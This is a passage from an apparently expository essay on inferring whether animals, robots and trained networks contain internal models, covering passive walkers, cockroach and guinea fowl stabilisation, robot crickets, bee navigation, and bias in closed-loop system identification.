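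The commenter's point matters for internal models because ruling out a table does not show that there is a model. The rule-following fielder uses a short rule that covers endlessly many flights, so the rule would easily pass Harwood's test without being a model of the ball's flight. Block describes another case, a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It needs no table of conversations, and it can keep up the imitation for a decade by solving the same equations. It contains a model, but of the person's body, and Block doubts that it would be intelligent.

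### Does agent-like behaviour imply an agent-like architecture?

Harwood calls his result a very weak selection theorem, meaning a proof that anything selected for a certain behaviour must have a certain structure. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, has asked about a much stronger one, which would show that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. An agent-like architecture, in his sense, has something like a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

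Garrabrant thinks a giant table may not be the counterexample it appears to be, because the only way to obtain one might be to have an agent-like architecture search for it. His longer version of the conjecture therefore requires an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. The table in the maze fits this well, since the experimenter copied it from a planner. Natural selection is a harder case. Variants were tried out in the real world, with no model of what would happen to them, and this produced bacteria that swim towards food.

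Garrabrant does not think the question is well specified yet, and mostly doubts that any definitions would make the claim both true and useful. Even if the claim were true, it might not help with forecasts. Someone who watched the second robot and inferred a planner somewhere in its history would be right, but would mispredict what the robot does at the closed door.

### Narrowing the candidates

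An observer can rule out some mechanisms by trying new inputs. Block's machine, for instance, has no reply in the sixty-first minute. Changing the environment, as the experimenter did by closing the passage, can distinguish a system that has stored what to do from one that has stored what leads where. Changing what an animal wants can do the same. The first choices after either change are the most informative, because a system with no model may relearn its responses from experience.

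Limits on memory and time exclude mechanisms that are too large or too slow. Even without such limits, an observer can tell the two ways of sorting names apart by timing them, because doubling a long list makes bubble sort take about four times as long and quicksort usually only a little more than twice as long. An observer can also take measurements inside the system, but some of the information may come from the rule used to interpret them.

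Some premises of the formal arguments don't hold for animals, which makes the mechanism easier to infer from behaviour. A brain can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings or run operations at whatever speed a theory requires, and a catcher has little time for a long search while the ball is in the air.

Animals are also harder to study this way than Moore's machines. Moore's experimenter can have identical copies of a machine whose rules never change, whereas an animal learns from the test itself, so the second blocked passage is not a repeat of the first. Animals also respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions, and their movements change what they sense next, which makes it harder to tell what the controller is doing. Harwood's test can't be applied to a rat, because nobody knows how many bits the program in its brain takes up.

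Trained neural networks suit these methods much better. An engineer can copy a network, reset it, run it on millions of inputs and read every parameter. The size of its files also puts an upper limit on the length of the program. But Harwood's bound assumes exactly correct answers, and networks make mistakes. A network might also store some examples and interpolate between them, so it could handle more cases than it stores without modelling what causes them. Some researchers describe language models as large tables of shallow circuits, and a size bound does not rule that out.

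## Movements the body stabilises without a controller

A spring-loaded hand can catch a ball without computing anything, but somebody has to reset it after each catch. Walking is harder to explain this way, because a walker repeats its movement indefinitely and has to recover from disturbances. Even so, some machines walk with no motor, sensors or controller. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes one with stiff legs, semicircular feet and a hinge at the hip. Its outer legs moved as a pair, which stopped it toppling sideways. McGeer started the machine by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait that depended on the slope. On a slope of 2.5% it walked at 0.46 m/s.

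### A wheel without a rim

McGeer explained this steadiness with a simpler object, a wagon wheel without a rim that rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. Let 2a be the angle between neighbouring spokes, l the length of a spoke, s the slope of the ground, and ω the wheel's speed of rotation just after a spoke lands. Assume that all the mass sits at the hub, that a landing spoke neither slips nor bounces, and that the weight passes to it instantly.

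While the wheel pivots on one spoke, the hub moves at right angles to that spoke. When the next spoke lands, the hub has to move at right angles to the new one instead, and the impact destroys the part of the motion that points along it. This multiplies the speed by cos 2a. During each step the hub also drops by 2l sin a sin s, and the fall adds 4(g/l) sin a sin s to the square of the speed. Putting the two together gives the step-to-step rule in Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, here in squared form:

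next ω² = cos²2a × [ω² + 4(g/l) sin a sin s].

The wheel rolls steadily when the next ω² equals the present one, which happens at

ω\*² = cot²2a × 4(g/l) sin a sin s.

Subtracting the steady case from the general one leaves

next ω² − ω\*² = cos²2a × (ω² − ω\*²).

A rimless wheel rolling downhill loses a fixed fraction of its kinetic energy each time a spoke hits the ground, and gains a fixed amount from each step down the slope. It therefore loses more than it gains when it is going too fast, and the reverse when it is going too slowly. Each step multiplies any deviation from its steady squared speed by cos²2a, where 2a is the angle between neighbouring spokes. With eight spokes, 2a is 45° and the deviation halves at each step, so a wheel that starts at twice its steady speed is within 5% of it after five steps.

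The rule holds only if the wheel has enough speed to carry its hub over the top of each spoke, which requires

ω² > 2(g/l)[1 − cos(a − s)].

For eight spokes a metre long on an 8° slope, the steady speed is 1.45 radians per second and the minimum is 0.79. If a knock leaves the wheel slower than that, it rocks back onto the previous spoke and comes to rest. On slopes gentler than about 4° an eight-spoked wheel has no steady rolling speed at all, and it stops however hard someone pushes it. (McGeer's own version allows for mass away from the hub, which reduces the loss at each impact.)

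No part of the wheel measures or compares anything, but its speeds are exactly what a controller would produce if it measured the error and corrected half of it at every step. Someone who recorded only the speeds might well conclude that the wheel contains such a controller. The observer could learn a little more from a lasting change in the slope. If the slope falls from 8° to 4°, the steady speed drops by about 30% and stays down, whereas an integral controller would bring it back to the set speed. This test can't exclude every kind of controller, because a proportional controller also leaves a lasting error, but the observer can exclude them all by looking inside the wheel.

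McGeer's biped is more complicated because its free leg has to swing forward in time for the next step. He calculated a similar result for it on the 2.5% slope, with each step shrinking a disturbance in speed to about 70% of its size.

### Adding a little power

Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built an unpowered walker with two legs, knees and swinging arms, which walked down a 3.1° slope at about half a metre per second. It needed the slope because gravity supplied its energy. *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that can walk on level ground because small actuators replace that energy.

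The Cornell robot has no motor at the hip. Its legs swing freely, and when a switch under one foot detects that the foot is about to land, a spring extends the opposite ankle and pushes the robot forward. Its program has 68 lines and receives about 20 bits of sensor data per step, of which about seven concern the ground. The Delft robot, which has air-powered muscles at its hips, needs about 30 lines and senses only the moment when a foot lands. Both robots have controllers, but these mostly time the supply of energy, and the mechanics of the legs determine the details of the motion.

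Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance. The Cornell robot used 11 watts to move 12.7 kg at about 0.4 m/s, a cost of 0.2, which is close to a human's. Collins and colleagues put the cost for Honda's humanoid Asimo at about 3.2, sixteen times as much. Asimo controlled every joint angle at all times, according to Machine Design's *They walk like men*. The comparison is somewhat favourable to the Cornell robot because it could only walk forward, whereas Asimo could also stop, turn and climb stairs.

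A passive design also doesn't guarantee low energy use. The third robot, from MIT, had a cost of transport of 10.5, mainly because it carried a powerful computer on a light body that walked slowly. The computer ran a learning algorithm. With the algorithm's outputs at zero, the robot could already walk down a ramp, and it learned to walk on the flat by trial and error on the real machine, in about two minutes in the better trials. It learned a stored policy that turns the body's tilt and rate of tilt into ankle commands. Neither the policy nor the learning used a model of the robot's dynamics, yet the policy was more stable than any controller the team had managed to design by hand. Starting from a body that almost walks by itself probably helped a good deal, since the algorithm only had to adjust a gait, not discover one.

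### A dead trout and a live one

Passive robots show that a body can steady a movement. The most direct way to test whether animal bodies do so is to remove the nervous system's commands. *Passive propulsion in vortex wakes* (Beal, Hover and colleagues, 2006) did this with a dead trout, placed downstream of a cylinder in flowing water. Water passing the cylinder sheds eddies from alternate sides, which form a regular pattern called a vortex street. The trout was well beyond the region where the cylinder's suction could pull it forward. Its flexible body bent in time with the eddies, took energy from them and moved upstream. A foil on a passive mount did the same.

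Movement in a dead fish cannot depend on a forward model, a policy or a reflex, but a living trout in the same place may still use neural control. Liao (2004), in *Neuromuscular control of trout swimming in a vortex street*, recorded rhythmic muscle activity in live trout holding position behind a cylinder. Liao suggests that the eddies may set the pace of a central pattern generator, a neural circuit that produces rhythmic commands. A living fish also has to find the wake and stay in it.

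### A cockroach with a cannon

A running cockroach is still sending commands to its muscles, so an experimenter needs another way to separate the body's response from the nervous system's. Jindrich and Full (2002) used timing in *Dynamic stabilization of rapid hexapedal locomotion*. They bolted a small plastic tube to the cockroach's back, loaded it with black powder and a ball bearing, and fired the bearing sideways while the animal ran. The recoil lasted less than 10 milliseconds and gave the cockroach a sideways speed almost ten times its usual maximum. Cameras filmed the run at 1,000 frames per second.

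The sideways speed began to fall 13 ms after the shot, on average, and was back to normal after 27 ms. A step takes about 50 ms, and the cockroaches often recovered before the next one began. The legs kept their usual rhythm throughout.

A reflex would have trouble acting so quickly. In a smaller and faster species of cockroach, at least 6.5 ms pass between a stimulus and the signal reaching the muscle. Muscles in the species that Jindrich and Full used take almost 10 ms more to begin producing force, so the leg could not start to push back for over 16 ms. An active muscle then takes about 36 ms to reach peak force, so a reflex strong enough to stop the sideways motion should have kept pushing after the cockroach recovered, but the recordings show no such overshoot.

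Jindrich and Full attribute much of the recovery to preflexes, the immediate resistance of muscles and other tissues to being stretched. A spring-and-damper model fitted to the recovery accounted for about three-quarters of the acceleration. The fitted spring had a stiffness of 15 newtons per metre, close to the 16 they had calculated for the ordinary sideways sway of a running cockroach. This agreement is better evidence than the fit alone, because the figure of 16 came from undisturbed running.

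The timing makes a reflex unlikely but does not exclude one. The 13 ms figure varied by about 5 ms from trial to trial, only 11 of 237 trials met the criteria for analysis, and nobody recorded the muscles. Georgia Tech's *How roaches run on rough terrian* (2015) describes a later experiment that did record them. Cockroaches ran over obstacles up to three times their hip height with no detectable change in the activation of key control muscles, although larger obstacles did change it. *The role of the mechanical system in control* (Kubow and Full, 1999) describes a simulated six-legged runner that repeated fixed commands without neural feedback and also steadied itself after disturbances to its speed.

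### A hole under tissue paper

In *Running over rough terrain reveals limb control for intrinsic stability*, Daley and Biewener (2006) had guinea fowl run along a track with a hole 8.5 cm deep, about 40% of leg length. Tissue paper made the hole look like solid floor. The foot broke through the paper and met the ground 26 ms late.

What happened next depended mostly on the angle of the leg at landing, which explained 80% of the variation in the load on the leg. A running bird swings its foot backwards just before landing. If the ground is missing, the leg keeps swinging and lands at a steeper angle, which changes the load on it even if the bird hasn't detected the hole.

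Muscle recordings support this explanation. Daley (2018), in *Understanding the Agility of Running Birds*, reports that peak force in one calf muscle fell by 81% in the hole, although the electrical activity that drives the muscle stayed the same. The muscle shortens quickly as the foot drops through the paper, so it develops less force. The bird's weight then stretches the muscle, which absorbs some of the energy the bird gained by falling.

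In Daley, Usherwood and colleagues (2006), *Running over rough terrain*, guinea fowl stumbled once in 19 runs over a hidden hole. When they could see the hole, they stumbled in 4 of 20 runs and stopped in another 6. The birds had never met the hole before, so slowing down may have been a sensible precaution against injury. With practice at a visible drop, guinea fowl kept up their speed and used much the same strategy as over the hidden one.

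The word "passive" would be misleading here, as Daley points out, because a muscle's response to a sudden stretch depends on how strongly the nervous system is already activating it, and an animal can learn which pattern of activation makes a gait robust. The rate at which the leg swings back matters too. A fast swing keeps the load on the leg even, but the foot may miss the ground entirely in a deep hole. Slowing the swing makes contact more certain but increases the load. Setting the rate beforehand is feedforward control. The animal may have arrived at that rate through a forward model or through many earlier stumbles, and its response to the hole is compatible with either.

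Reflexes may also contribute. Daley, Felix and Biewener (2007), in *Running stability is enhanced by a proximo-distal gradient in joint neuromechanical control*, allow that reflexes might be fast enough to change muscle activity within the disturbed step, and muscle activity does rise when a bird steps up onto an obstacle. At lower speeds it rises before the bird reaches the obstacle, especially when the obstacle is easy to see. So the same bird may anticipate obstacles when walking and rely much more on its mechanics when running. That reliance has a drawback on poor ground. Goldsmith, Hall and Daley (2026), in *Faster fowl fall frequently*, studied guinea fowl running straight and turning on high- and low-friction surfaces, and found that faster birds fell more often.

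### Measuring the body's share

Researchers often call the body's contribution "morphological computation", and some have tried to put a number on it. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, compare the state of the body and its surroundings now (W), the command (A) and the next state (W′). One of their measures is

I(W′; W | A),

the number of bits that the present state adds to a prediction of the next state when the command is already known. A high value credits the body and its surroundings. Another measure starts from I(W′; A | W), the number of bits that the command adds when the present state is already known. It divides this by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from one, so that a score of 1 means the command adds nothing.

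The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a shutter is equally likely to be open or closed, stays as it is from one moment to the next, and has a motor that always receives the matching command, "hold open" or "hold closed". Either the command or the present state is then enough to predict the next state perfectly. By one measure, the present state adds 0 bits to what the command already tells us, so the body seems to contribute nothing. The other measure is 1, because the present state is sufficient by itself, so the motor seems to contribute nothing. Both calculations are correct, and the record would be identical whether the motor or simple friction held the shutter. To find out which does, an experimenter has to break the link between state and command, by cutting the power or sending random commands. The dead trout is informative because death breaks the same link.

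*Quantifying control effort of biological and technical movements* (Haeufle et al., 2014) measures how much sensor information a controller needs to produce a given movement. In simulation, a hopper with a muscle driven by a simple reflex needed 32 bits, while one with an electric motor and a conventional feedback controller needed 660. The measure is practical for engineers because it lets them compare very different machines. However, the two hoppers differ in both controller and actuator, so the whole difference can't be due to the muscle alone.

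### Whether the body computes

Müller and Hoffmann (2017), in *What Is Morphological Computation?*, object to the idea that a brain "offloads" computation to the body. They argue that in most of the usual examples, the body makes control or perception easier but computes nothing in any useful sense. They reserve "morphological computation" for rarer cases such as physical reservoir computing. In that method, an engineer feeds a signal into a soft body as a series of pushes, reads sensors along the body, and combines the readings to obtain some function of the signal.

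Müller and Hoffmann's usage seems preferable to the broader one because it separates two findings. A steady gait is evidence about mechanics, and whether the legs also process information for some other part of the animal requires separate evidence. The argument for the broader usage is that a stiff robot would need a computer to do what the springy one does without it, but this shows only that computation is one way to get the result. A robot arm could hold up a cup by calculating forces a thousand times a second, but nobody thinks a table performs those calculations when it holds up the same cup.

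### Where the tuning came from

Bodies that stabilise themselves usually do so within narrow limits. The Cornell robot, when best tuned, walked successfully on about 30% of attempts. It failed when its launch did not match its gait closely enough, and it also fell on uneven ground. McGeer calculated that his biped would be unstable on slopes below 0.8%. The cockroaches can cope with much more, but they did not recover within a step on smooth surfaces, where their feet had less grip.

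A body can come to suit its surroundings through trial and error, simulation or, possibly, natural selection. Collins and colleagues tried feet of various curvatures and stiffnesses on the Cornell robot, and only one combination let it walk successfully. For the MIT robot, they improved the shape of the feet in a computer simulation, for a given leg length, hip width and distribution of mass. That simulation was an explicit model of a walking machine, but the finished robot contained only the resulting feet. Like the table copied from a planner, it was designed using a model that it can't use when the ground changes. Natural selection may have tuned the legs of cockroaches and guinea fowl to the ground they run on without any such simulation.

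## Robots that test whether simple circuits suffice

McGeer built a machine that walked without a controller, which showed that a machine can walk without one. Researchers can test claims about small nervous systems in the same way. They build the smallest mechanism proposed for a behaviour into a robot, give the robot the stimuli that biologists give the animal, and compare how the two behave, including their mistakes.

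In *What does robotics offer animal behaviour?*, Webb (2000) argues that building a controller forces its designer to specify it completely and tests it in real surroundings that are hard to simulate. She also warns that the limited tests in some of this work don't justify its conclusions. Her own robot crickets illustrate both points.

### A robot that follows a song

A female cricket finds a male by walking towards his song, so she has to recognise the song of her own species and locate it. *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, by Webb and Harrison, describes a robot with no separate circuit for recognition, though it's natural to suppose that each task has its own circuit.

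The structure of a cricket's ears helps it locate a song. The song has a pitch of about 4.7 kHz and a wavelength of 6–7 cm, but the ears, on the cricket's front legs, are only 1–2 cm apart. Air tubes connect them, so sound reaches both sides of each eardrum, which moves with the difference. Webb and Reeve's *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour* describes an electronic version with two microphones 18 mm apart. Each ear subtracts a delayed copy of the other microphone's signal from its own. The delay is 53 microseconds, a quarter of a cycle of the song and about the time sound takes to travel 18 mm.

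Suppose a sound s(t) comes from the left, so that it reaches the right microphone 53 µs late. Then

left ear = s(t) − s(t − 106 µs)

right ear = s(t − 53 µs) − s(t − 53 µs) = 0.

Since 106 µs is half a cycle at 4.7 kHz, the two terms in the left ear have opposite signs, and subtracting one from the other doubles the amplitude. The signal in the right ear is zero. At twice the pitch, 106 µs would be a whole cycle and the signal would be zero in both ears, so the arrangement also favours songs at 4.7 kHz. When the experimenters played two songs of different pitch together, the robot was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kHz, although it had no pitch filter.

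The first controller had four simulated neurons, an auditory neuron and a motor neuron on each side. Each auditory neuron excited the motor neuron on its own side, which turned the robot that way. The auditory neuron also weakened the connection between the two neurons on the other side. A louder sound made an auditory neuron fire sooner, so the one nearer the song usually blocked the other side before it could turn the robot.

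The connections to the motor neurons weaken under rapid firing and need a gap to recover, so only the start of each sound pulse has much effect. A motor neuron needs several starts close together before it fires. A continuous tone has too few starts to make it fire, and in a slow song the effect of one start fades before the next.

Webb and Harrison tested the robot with pulses repeating every 18 to 82 milliseconds. It tracked the song at intervals from 26 to 58 ms, and most closely from 34 to 50 ms, much as crickets do. It also matched crickets in tests that biologists had taken as evidence of a separate recogniser. When a song played from directly overhead, the robot wandered as if tracking something. Adding a continuous tone on one side made it turn away from the tone, towards the side where the song's pattern was clearer. Given two identical songs, it went to the louder one.

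### What the crickets did differently

If two speakers play the same song and one starts each pulse slightly earlier, this circuit should turn the robot towards the earlier speaker. Webb and Reeve report that crickets tested this way did not turn towards it.

Finer measurements gave stronger evidence against the simple circuit. When successive pulses came from alternate sides, crickets steered towards each pulse within about 50 ms. A cricket can't identify a rhythm from one pulse, so it must begin turning before it has recognised the song. Crickets also turned towards chirps with the wrong rhythm if these came in the middle of a correct song. This suggests that crickets steer by a fast reflex, and that a separate recognition process adjusts the reflex's strength over two to five seconds.

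The cricket probably does have a separate recogniser, even though a robot without one passed the earlier tests. Webb and Harrison had claimed only that the evidence then available required nothing more complex, which was correct. *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (Webb, 2001) distinguishes how well a model matches an animal's behaviour from how accurately it represents the mechanism. The four-neuron robot matched the cricket's behaviour well in the tests of the time but represented the mechanism poorly.

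A revised robot has a direct path from ear to motor, and a slower recognition circuit strengthens that path. The robot reproduces crickets' turns towards single pulses, but in an open arena it follows smooth curves, whereas crickets walk in fairly straight segments with pauses and sharp turns. The proposed circuit might be at fault, but Webb and Reeve note that the robot's wide turning circle also limits its paths.

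Failed builds have the same ambiguity. Webb and Reeve tried to implement another group's suggestion that a neuron detects the start of each pulse from a brief peak in firing rate. Their version had to respond to differences of less than a millisecond between spikes, so ordinary noise would disrupt it. This counts against the suggestion as they built it, but does not rule out every mechanism of this kind, because a real neuron might have some property that the simulated one lacked.

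### Suppressing a signal instead of predicting it

Webb and Harrison also gave a larger robot a visual reflex that insects use to hold a straight course. If the whole scene appears to rotate, the robot turns to compensate. They first added the reflex's output to the commands from the sound circuit. This failed at once, because each turn towards the song made the scene appear to rotate, and the reflex turned the robot back.

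Webb and Harrison had the sound circuit switch off the visual reflex during a turn. This was simpler than using a forward model to predict the rotation that each turn should produce and subtracting that prediction from the visual signal. They point out that the prediction would need the right size and timing, and that the visual signal depends on the patterns in view as well as the speed of turning.

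On a flat floor, the reflex made no significant difference to average path length. When the left motor was made to run 20% faster than the right, the robot reached the speaker in only half of ten trials without the reflex. With the reflex, its tracks were about as good as before. Suppression was therefore enough for this task, without a predictive signal.

This bears on whether insects have forward models, a question Webb discussed in a 2004 review. An insect that ignores visual motion during its own turns might just be blocking the signal, as the singing cricket may only turn down its hearing. A gust of wind during the turn could show whether the insect is blocking the signal or predicting it. A controller with a good prediction could subtract the expected rotation and correct the rest, while one that had blocked the signal could not correct anything until the turn ended. Webb and Harrison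 mention an intermediate proposal for fruit flies, in which the fly suppresses its response to visual motion in the expected direction but still responds to motion in the opposite one.

### How a bee could store the way home

Bees and ants can wander from the nest and then return in a straight line. They do this by path integration, adding up the distance and direction of each part of the journey. In 2017, Stone and colleagues proposed a circuit for path integration based on the anatomy of the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain.

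As *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* explains, one group of neurons encodes the insect's heading relative to the sky along eight directions, 45° apart. A second group accumulates speed, which the insect senses from the flow of the scene past its eyes. In idealised form, the store for direction φᵢ adds

distance moved × cos(heading − φᵢ)

at every step. An ant that walks 30 m east and then 40 m north leaves 30 in the east store, 40 in the north store, about 49 in the north-east store and 7 in the north-west store, with matching negative values opposite. (Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so a real circuit would need to represent these as changes from a resting level.) Together the eight values form a wave, R cos(Θ − φᵢ), where R is the ant's distance from the nest, here 50 m, and Θ is its direction, here 53° north of east.

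To get home, the insect has to compare this wave with its current heading. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* describes offset connections between columns of neurons that make this comparison. If one comparison is offset to the left and another equally to the right, the difference between them is proportional to R sin(H − h), where H is the direction of home and h is the current heading. This signal turns the insect towards home and falls to zero when the insect faces home. According to *The internal maps of insects* (Webb, 2019), the simulated circuit reliably returns to its starting point and then produces search patterns like an insect's, with no separate rule for searching.

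The circuit explicitly represents the insect's present position, in a part that an experimenter could in principle find and alter. However, it is not a forward model, because it adds up only movements that the insect has already made. The represented position can also be wrong. If someone carries an ant to a new place, the ant runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the old one.

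The evidence for the circuit goes beyond matching behaviour because much of its wiring is taken from the brain. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, a study of the connections in a fruit fly's brain, describes an architecture that directly suggests this way of storing a vector. But a wiring diagram does not show what the neurons store while an insect walks.

### Shortcuts without a map

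Bees can also fly directly between two feeding sites along a route they have never taken. Many researchers took such shortcuts as evidence of a cognitive map, which represents many places in one coordinate system, so the animal can work out a route between any two of them.

In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) simulated an insect that takes shortcuts without such a map. Its network has a path integrator, a remembered vector for each feeding site, and memories of landmarks, each of which supplies a direction to travel. Other units determine whether the insect is heading out or home, and to which site. No part of the network can subtract one stored vector from another.

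Suppose site A is 100 m east of the nest and site B is 100 m north. The simulated insect reaches A and finds no food, so the memory for B becomes active. The path integrator reads 100 m east, and the insect moves to make it read 100 m north, which takes it straight north-west to B. It never uses its memory of A, because the walk there has already set the integrator.

Cruse and Wehner also simulated an experiment by Randolf Menzel and colleagues, who caught bees at a feeder, released them elsewhere and followed them by radar. The bees first flew the course that would have led home from the feeder, then searched in loops, and then most flew straight to the hive. Menzel's team thought the bees had located themselves on a mental map. The simulated bee did much the same when its search happened to bring it to a familiar landmark for which it had stored the direction home.

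Some real bees flew to the feeder before going home. To reproduce this, Cruse and Wehner had to assume that the drives to go out and to go home were both active and alternated, and they could not explain why both would be active. They also set the landmark directions by hand instead of having the network learn them. The simulation shows that a suitably prepared network without a map can produce these flights, but it does not show that bees acquire such a network.

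Webb argues that an insect of this kind already has an implicit geometric map, because its stored vectors all start at the nest and use the same compass. Researchers still dispute whether insects can use this information as a map, for example to plan a route or to work out their coordinates from a view.

### Bees with the wrong time

Bees use the sun as a compass and correct for its movement with an internal clock. Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues used this to test Cruse and Wehner's account in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (2014). A bee whose clock is wrong should fly the wrong way if each landmark triggers an instruction such as "fly north-east", but not if the bee uses the layout of the terrain.

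They shifted the bees' clocks with six hours of anaesthesia and released them in a flat field with almost no visible skyline. The anaesthetised bees set off on average about 62° away from the direction other bees took, as expected with a shifted clock. But 19 of 24 returned to the hive, compared with 11 of 13 of the others, and the team found no difference in how long the later part of the flight took.

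This is a serious problem for the hypothesis of stored compass directions, but the sample was small. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The factor for "no effect" was 3.54 against an alternative that allowed anything from no effect to a severe one. Against an alternative in which the shift reduced successful returns by at most 20%, it was only 1.05, which is practically no evidence either way.

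Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, replied that the experiment had not accounted for another mechanism. Without a compass or a map, an insect can store a view taken while facing home and later turn until the current view matches it as closely as possible. They reconstructed the skyline around the field and found that, at two release points, the best match with a view from the feeder lay close to the direction of the hive. They also suggested that the anaesthetic might have erased the bees' home vector instead of shifting their clocks, because at least 8 of the 24 bees first flew in the direction of the feeder, which was also the direction a shifted clock predicted.

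View matching is a good reason to reject the word "proves" in Cheeseman and colleagues' title. But both of those release points were in a second experiment, in which a line of bushes was visible and even the anaesthetised bees set off in much the same direction as the others. For the first experiment, which is harder to explain, Cheung and colleagues have to rely on patterns on the ground, and they did not show that these would have been enough.

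Later work has made some intermediate positions more plausible. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees keep several vectors in long-term memory and can recall them at a familiar place to get home. Webb's simplest model, which has no links between views and vectors, does not obviously allow for this. Cruse and Wehner's network does link landmarks with directions, so the finding does not establish that bees have a full map. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* describes a possible "vector map", with several places and vectors but no common coordinate system for the whole area.

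Anatomical evidence may help where flight paths have not. *A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* identifies neurons that could carry stored vectors between long-term memory and the path integrator. If they do, each neuron should connect to particular columns of the integrator, which researchers can check by tracing the connections.

### Reaching with simulated spinal circuits

Tsianos, Goodner and Loeb applied the method to a limb in 2014, using a simulation instead of a robot. Their simulated spinal circuits learned to reach without an explicit model of the arm. Equations in the simulation took the place of a physical arm, but the controller had no copy of them.

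The result weakens any argument that an arm is too complicated to control without an explicit model. It does not show that people reach this way, since the human brain could add a forward model to spinal circuits that already handle much of the control. An unfamiliar load or a sudden change in the arm might distinguish the two accounts, provided that researchers first specify the errors each one predicts.

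### When to prefer the simpler mechanism

Cruse and Wehner state that if a network without a map can definitely do what insects do, researchers can drop the map as the more complex hypothesis. This is reasonable only if the network is simpler. The network avoids general calculations with stored vectors, but it needs separate landmark memories for outward and homeward trips, units to switch between them, and an extra assumption for the bees that visited the feeder. A map might need fewer special cases, and the path integrator already subtracts one vector from another.

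The case for the simpler mechanism is stronger when other evidence shows that the animal has the mechanism's parts, and when the more complex one adds only an ability that the animal has never shown. Even then, simplicity is a better reason to test a mechanism first than to conclude that the animal has it. Webb and Reeve also modelled song recognition about as simply as possible, with a single neuron that resonates at a preferred rhythm. The neuron responds best to 25 pulses a second, with a smaller peak at half that rate. Bush crickets show the same second peak, but experiments on the field cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus* have not found it.

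## Recovering a controller from a closed loop

Building a robot tests a mechanism that somebody has already proposed. A researcher can also record what an animal does and try to work out its controller from the recordings, which engineers call system identification. When a person stands, activity in the leg muscles moves the body, and the body's sway, detected by the senses, changes the muscle activity. Because each affects the other, recording both and regressing one on the other is not enough to recover the controller.

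### What a regression finds in a loop

Let u be the command to the muscles and y the movement of the body. Knocks from outside add a disturbance d to the movement, and random variation in the nervous system adds motor noise n to the command:

y = Pu + d and u = −Cy + n.

P is the plant and C the controller. At a single frequency each is a number that gives the size of the response. (In general these are complex numbers, whose angles give the timing, and C\* below is the complex conjugate of C. The examples use ordinary numbers, for which C\* = C.) Solving the two equations together gives

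y = (Pn + d)/(1 + PC) and u = (n − Cd)/(1 + PC).

An analyst who wants the plant would regress y on u, dividing their covariance by the variance of u. If d and n are independent and have power S_d and S_n, the answer is

estimate of P = (P S_n − C\* S_d)/(S_n + |C|² S_d).

The second term in the numerator biases the estimate. It comes from disturbances that move the body and then, through the controller, change the command. If P = 2, C = 3 and S_n = S_d = 1, the estimate is (2 − 3)/(1 + 9) = −0.1, although the true value is 2. A longer recording doesn't help, because the formula already assumes an infinitely long one. Without motor noise, the estimate becomes −1/C, so the analyst mistakes the negative inverse of the controller for the plant.

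The reverse regression, of u on y, should give the controller, −C. It gives

(P\* S_n − C S_d)/(|P|² S_n + S_d),

which is −0.2 in the example when the right answer is −3. If there is no disturbance, it gives 1/P. An analyst could easily report this as an inverse model inside the animal, since it turns each movement into the command that would produce it. But nothing in the animal has computed it. The commands caused the movements, and the regression has run the plant backwards.

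A cleverer calculation on the same data would not be enough either, because the recording in the example gives only three numbers to determine four unknowns. These are the variance of y (5/49), the variance of u (10/49) and their covariance (−1/49). A plant of 1 with a controller of 11/6, and noise powers of about 0.47 for n and 0.35 for d, would produce the same three numbers.

### Adding a probe

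An experimenter can solve this by adding to the command an external probe signal r that is independent of d and n. The part of y that varies with r is P/(1 + PC) times r, and the part of u that varies with r is 1/(1 + PC) times r. In the example, these are 2r/7 and r/7, and their ratio is 2, the true plant. The noise drops out because it is independent of r.

To find the controller, the experimenter adds the probe to the output that the controller senses, for instance by pushing the body. A one-unit push changes y by 1/7 and u by −3/7. Dividing the change in u by the change in y gives −3, which is −C.

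What a probe can reveal depends on where it enters the loop. If an experimenter tilts the visual scene around a standing person, the person senses a sway that has not happened. The scene affects the body only through the muscles, so the ratio of real sway to muscle activity gives the plant. To recover the controller from the same probe, the analyst must add the false sway to the real one, but the size of the false sway depends on how much weight the person gives to vision, which the analyst may not know.

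*On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) compares the two approaches for precision machines and finds a significant bias in the direct estimate from u to y, but none in the estimate that uses the outside signal. *Direct closed-loop identification of continuous-time systems using fixed-pole observer model* (2022) allows the outside signals to be unknown as long as they vary richly enough, but it assumes that the plant belongs to a known family. Probes also work less well on nonlinear systems because, according to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), noise that returns through the controller can depend on the probe, which biases the result. Muscles are nonlinear, so small probes are safer than large ones.

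An animal that learns a forward model of its own body faces a version of the same problem from inside the loop. *Neural optimal feedback control with local learning rules* (2021) notes that a controller's commands become correlated with past noise, so standard estimation methods fail. The simulated network it proposes still learns its plant while controlling it, without a separate practice period.

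### Standing upright

Many studies of balance have made this error. They recorded muscle activity, the body's centre of mass and the centre of pressure under the feet, and related them by linear regression or cross-correlation. *Comparison of different methods to identify and quantify balance control* (2005) describes this as applying an open-loop method to a closed loop, and argues that only known external perturbations can separate the body's mechanics from the mechanism that controls it.

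Plain measurements of sway are no more reliable, because they depend on internal noise that nobody has measured. In the example, doubling the power of both kinds of noise increases the variance of the sway about as much as weakening the controller from 3 to 2. A doctor who sees a patient sway more than usual can't tell which of these is the cause. *Implementation of a Central Sensorimotor Integration Test* gives this difficulty in tracing a problem to one subsystem as a reason for using system identification in the clinic.

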